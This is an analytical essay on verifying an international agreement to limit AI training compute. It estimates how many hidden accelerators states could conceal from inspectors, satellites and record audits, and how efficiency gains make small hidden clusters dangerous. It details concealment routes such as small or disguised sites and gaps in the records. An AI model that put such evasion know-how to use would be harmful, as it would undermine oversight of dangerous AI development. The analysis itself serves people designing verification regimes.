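A host can switch off, convert or shred every accelerator on the inventory and still train a model on accelerators that were never listed. AI Frontiers compares secret training in a thoroughly inspected laboratory to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That may be true of inspected laboratories, but a host could also train at a site the inspectors don't know about.

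*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the sites that held about 3 million of them, or 15 percent. It had looked only for large sites, so a government could certainly find more.

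Epoch had also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, though not necessarily to specific buildings. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The actual limit is probably much lower, because a million H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt of power.

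Satellites can help to find large sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size has large cooling equipment on a building of only about 2,000 square metres, which looks odd from above. A data centre with 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

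All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could put the accelerators inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger number would be difficult to conceal.

### Records, visits and informants

Tracing the chips through Fithian's paper trails, instead of looking for the buildings, should work well for ordinary companies but less well for smugglers. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. In the alleged Southeast Asian fraud, sales records would have shown who bought the servers, but not where they went next.

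Manufacturers' records are harder to avoid. Inspectors could add up all the chips the factories have shipped, then subtract those that are in the inventory or have a destruction certificate. The remainder would be chips that are hidden or lost, or errors in the records. This method is good for detecting that a large number of chips is missing, but much less reliable for proving that none are, because even a small error in the records could account for many chips. If the total of 20.2 million were wrong by only 1 percent, the discrepancy would be about 200,000 chips, twice as many as in the largest example above.

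Challenge inspections could follow up a suspicion, but inspectors couldn't visit every possible site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. At ten visits a day, inspectors could visit them all in one to four months. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 100 H100s, and these would take about three to eight years. Neither figure includes disguised sites. A state may also refuse entry to its military bases, whether or not it has anything to hide.

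Whistleblowers may be the best protection against a very large secret project. People have to install the accelerators, run the power plant and design the model, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding informants, and interviewing researchers with the relevant skills, who number only thousands or tens of thousands. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of these researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But a site with 100 accelerators may employ only a few people who could talk, and a secret programme would need far fewer scientists if AI systems could do the research.

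These methods will work best before the agreement comes into force, because owners have less reason to hide chips they can still use freely. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips. Scher and colleagues consider a staged deadline, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 within another 30 days. Staging would match the pace at which intelligence agencies can search, but it would also give the owners of smaller sites more time to move their hardware.

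### Why destruction makes hidden chips more valuable

Destroying declared accelerators makes hidden ones a bigger advantage, even though the hidden ones get no faster. Suppose the parties have declared 20 million accelerators and one of them has hidden another 100,000, about 0.5 percent of the total. If the parties destroy 19 million of the declared accelerators, the hidden share rises to about 9 percent. If they destroy all 20 million, the hidden accelerators are the only ones left in the world, and the party that hid them has no competitor.

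A shutdown leaves the other countries more able to respond to cheating than destruction does. If they discover a secret project, they can restart their own accelerators in hours or weeks. Gan's model relies on this threat to deter cheating. A country whose accelerators had been reduced to 5-millimetre fragments would need some other threat, such as sanctions or, if it could locate the hidden site, an attack.

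However, restarting would mean resuming the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. MIRI believes superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, and anyone who agrees will see little value in keeping accelerators for that purpose. The argument for keeping them is more persuasive to a government that mainly fears a rival getting ahead.

Leaving the declared accelerators running also has a disadvantage, because they can do part of the work for the hidden ones, as in Clymer's example of reinforcement learning split between declared servers and a secret site. If the declared servers were off, the secret site would have to do all the work itself. A shutdown therefore seems better than either alternative while the amount of hidden hardware is unknown, because it prevents this sharing of work and preserves the means to respond.

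The prospect of destruction could also make the inventory less complete. Under a monitoring agreement, an owner who declares an H100 can go on earning money from it. If declaring it means losing a $31,000 chip, the owner has a strong incentive to hide it. Generous compensation would help with companies, though probably not with a military that wants the computing power more than the money. It would make sense to finish the inventory and spend a year or two searching for hidden chips before destroying many. In the meantime, the parties could store essential parts abroad to slow any restart, and destroy only accelerators that were broken or due for retirement.

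### How many hidden chips would matter

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. How many chips are dangerous depends on the compute limit. About 80 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a year. Satellite imagery has no realistic chance of revealing so few chips, and even good accounting might not show that they are missing. Reaching a looser limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 40,000 H100s, which satellites could easily detect if the host made no effort to hide them.

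The figure of 40,000 H100s will soon be too high if training methods keep getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many H100s would then be enough to train, in one year, a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today. The tenfold rate is an intermediate example.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
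|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 40,000 | 13,000 | 4,400 | 1,500 |
| 10-fold | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| 60-fold | 40,000 | 670 | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

Even at the slowest rate, the hidden cluster would shrink below the satellites' detection limit of about 10,000 chips in less than two years. At the tenfold rate, inspectors would be looking for the equivalent of four shipping containers by then.

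Hidden accelerators would also break down, but far too slowly to offset gains in efficiency. If 5 percent failed each year and the host couldn't replace them, 100,000 would shrink to about 77,000 in five years. If efficiency tripled each year, those 77,000 could do work that would take nearly 19 million today, which is almost the entire stock that Epoch counted.

Scher and colleagues want restrictions on research partly because progress is sometimes sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computation needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another discovery like that, a stock of hidden chips that inspectors had considered harmless could become dangerous even if no one added to it.
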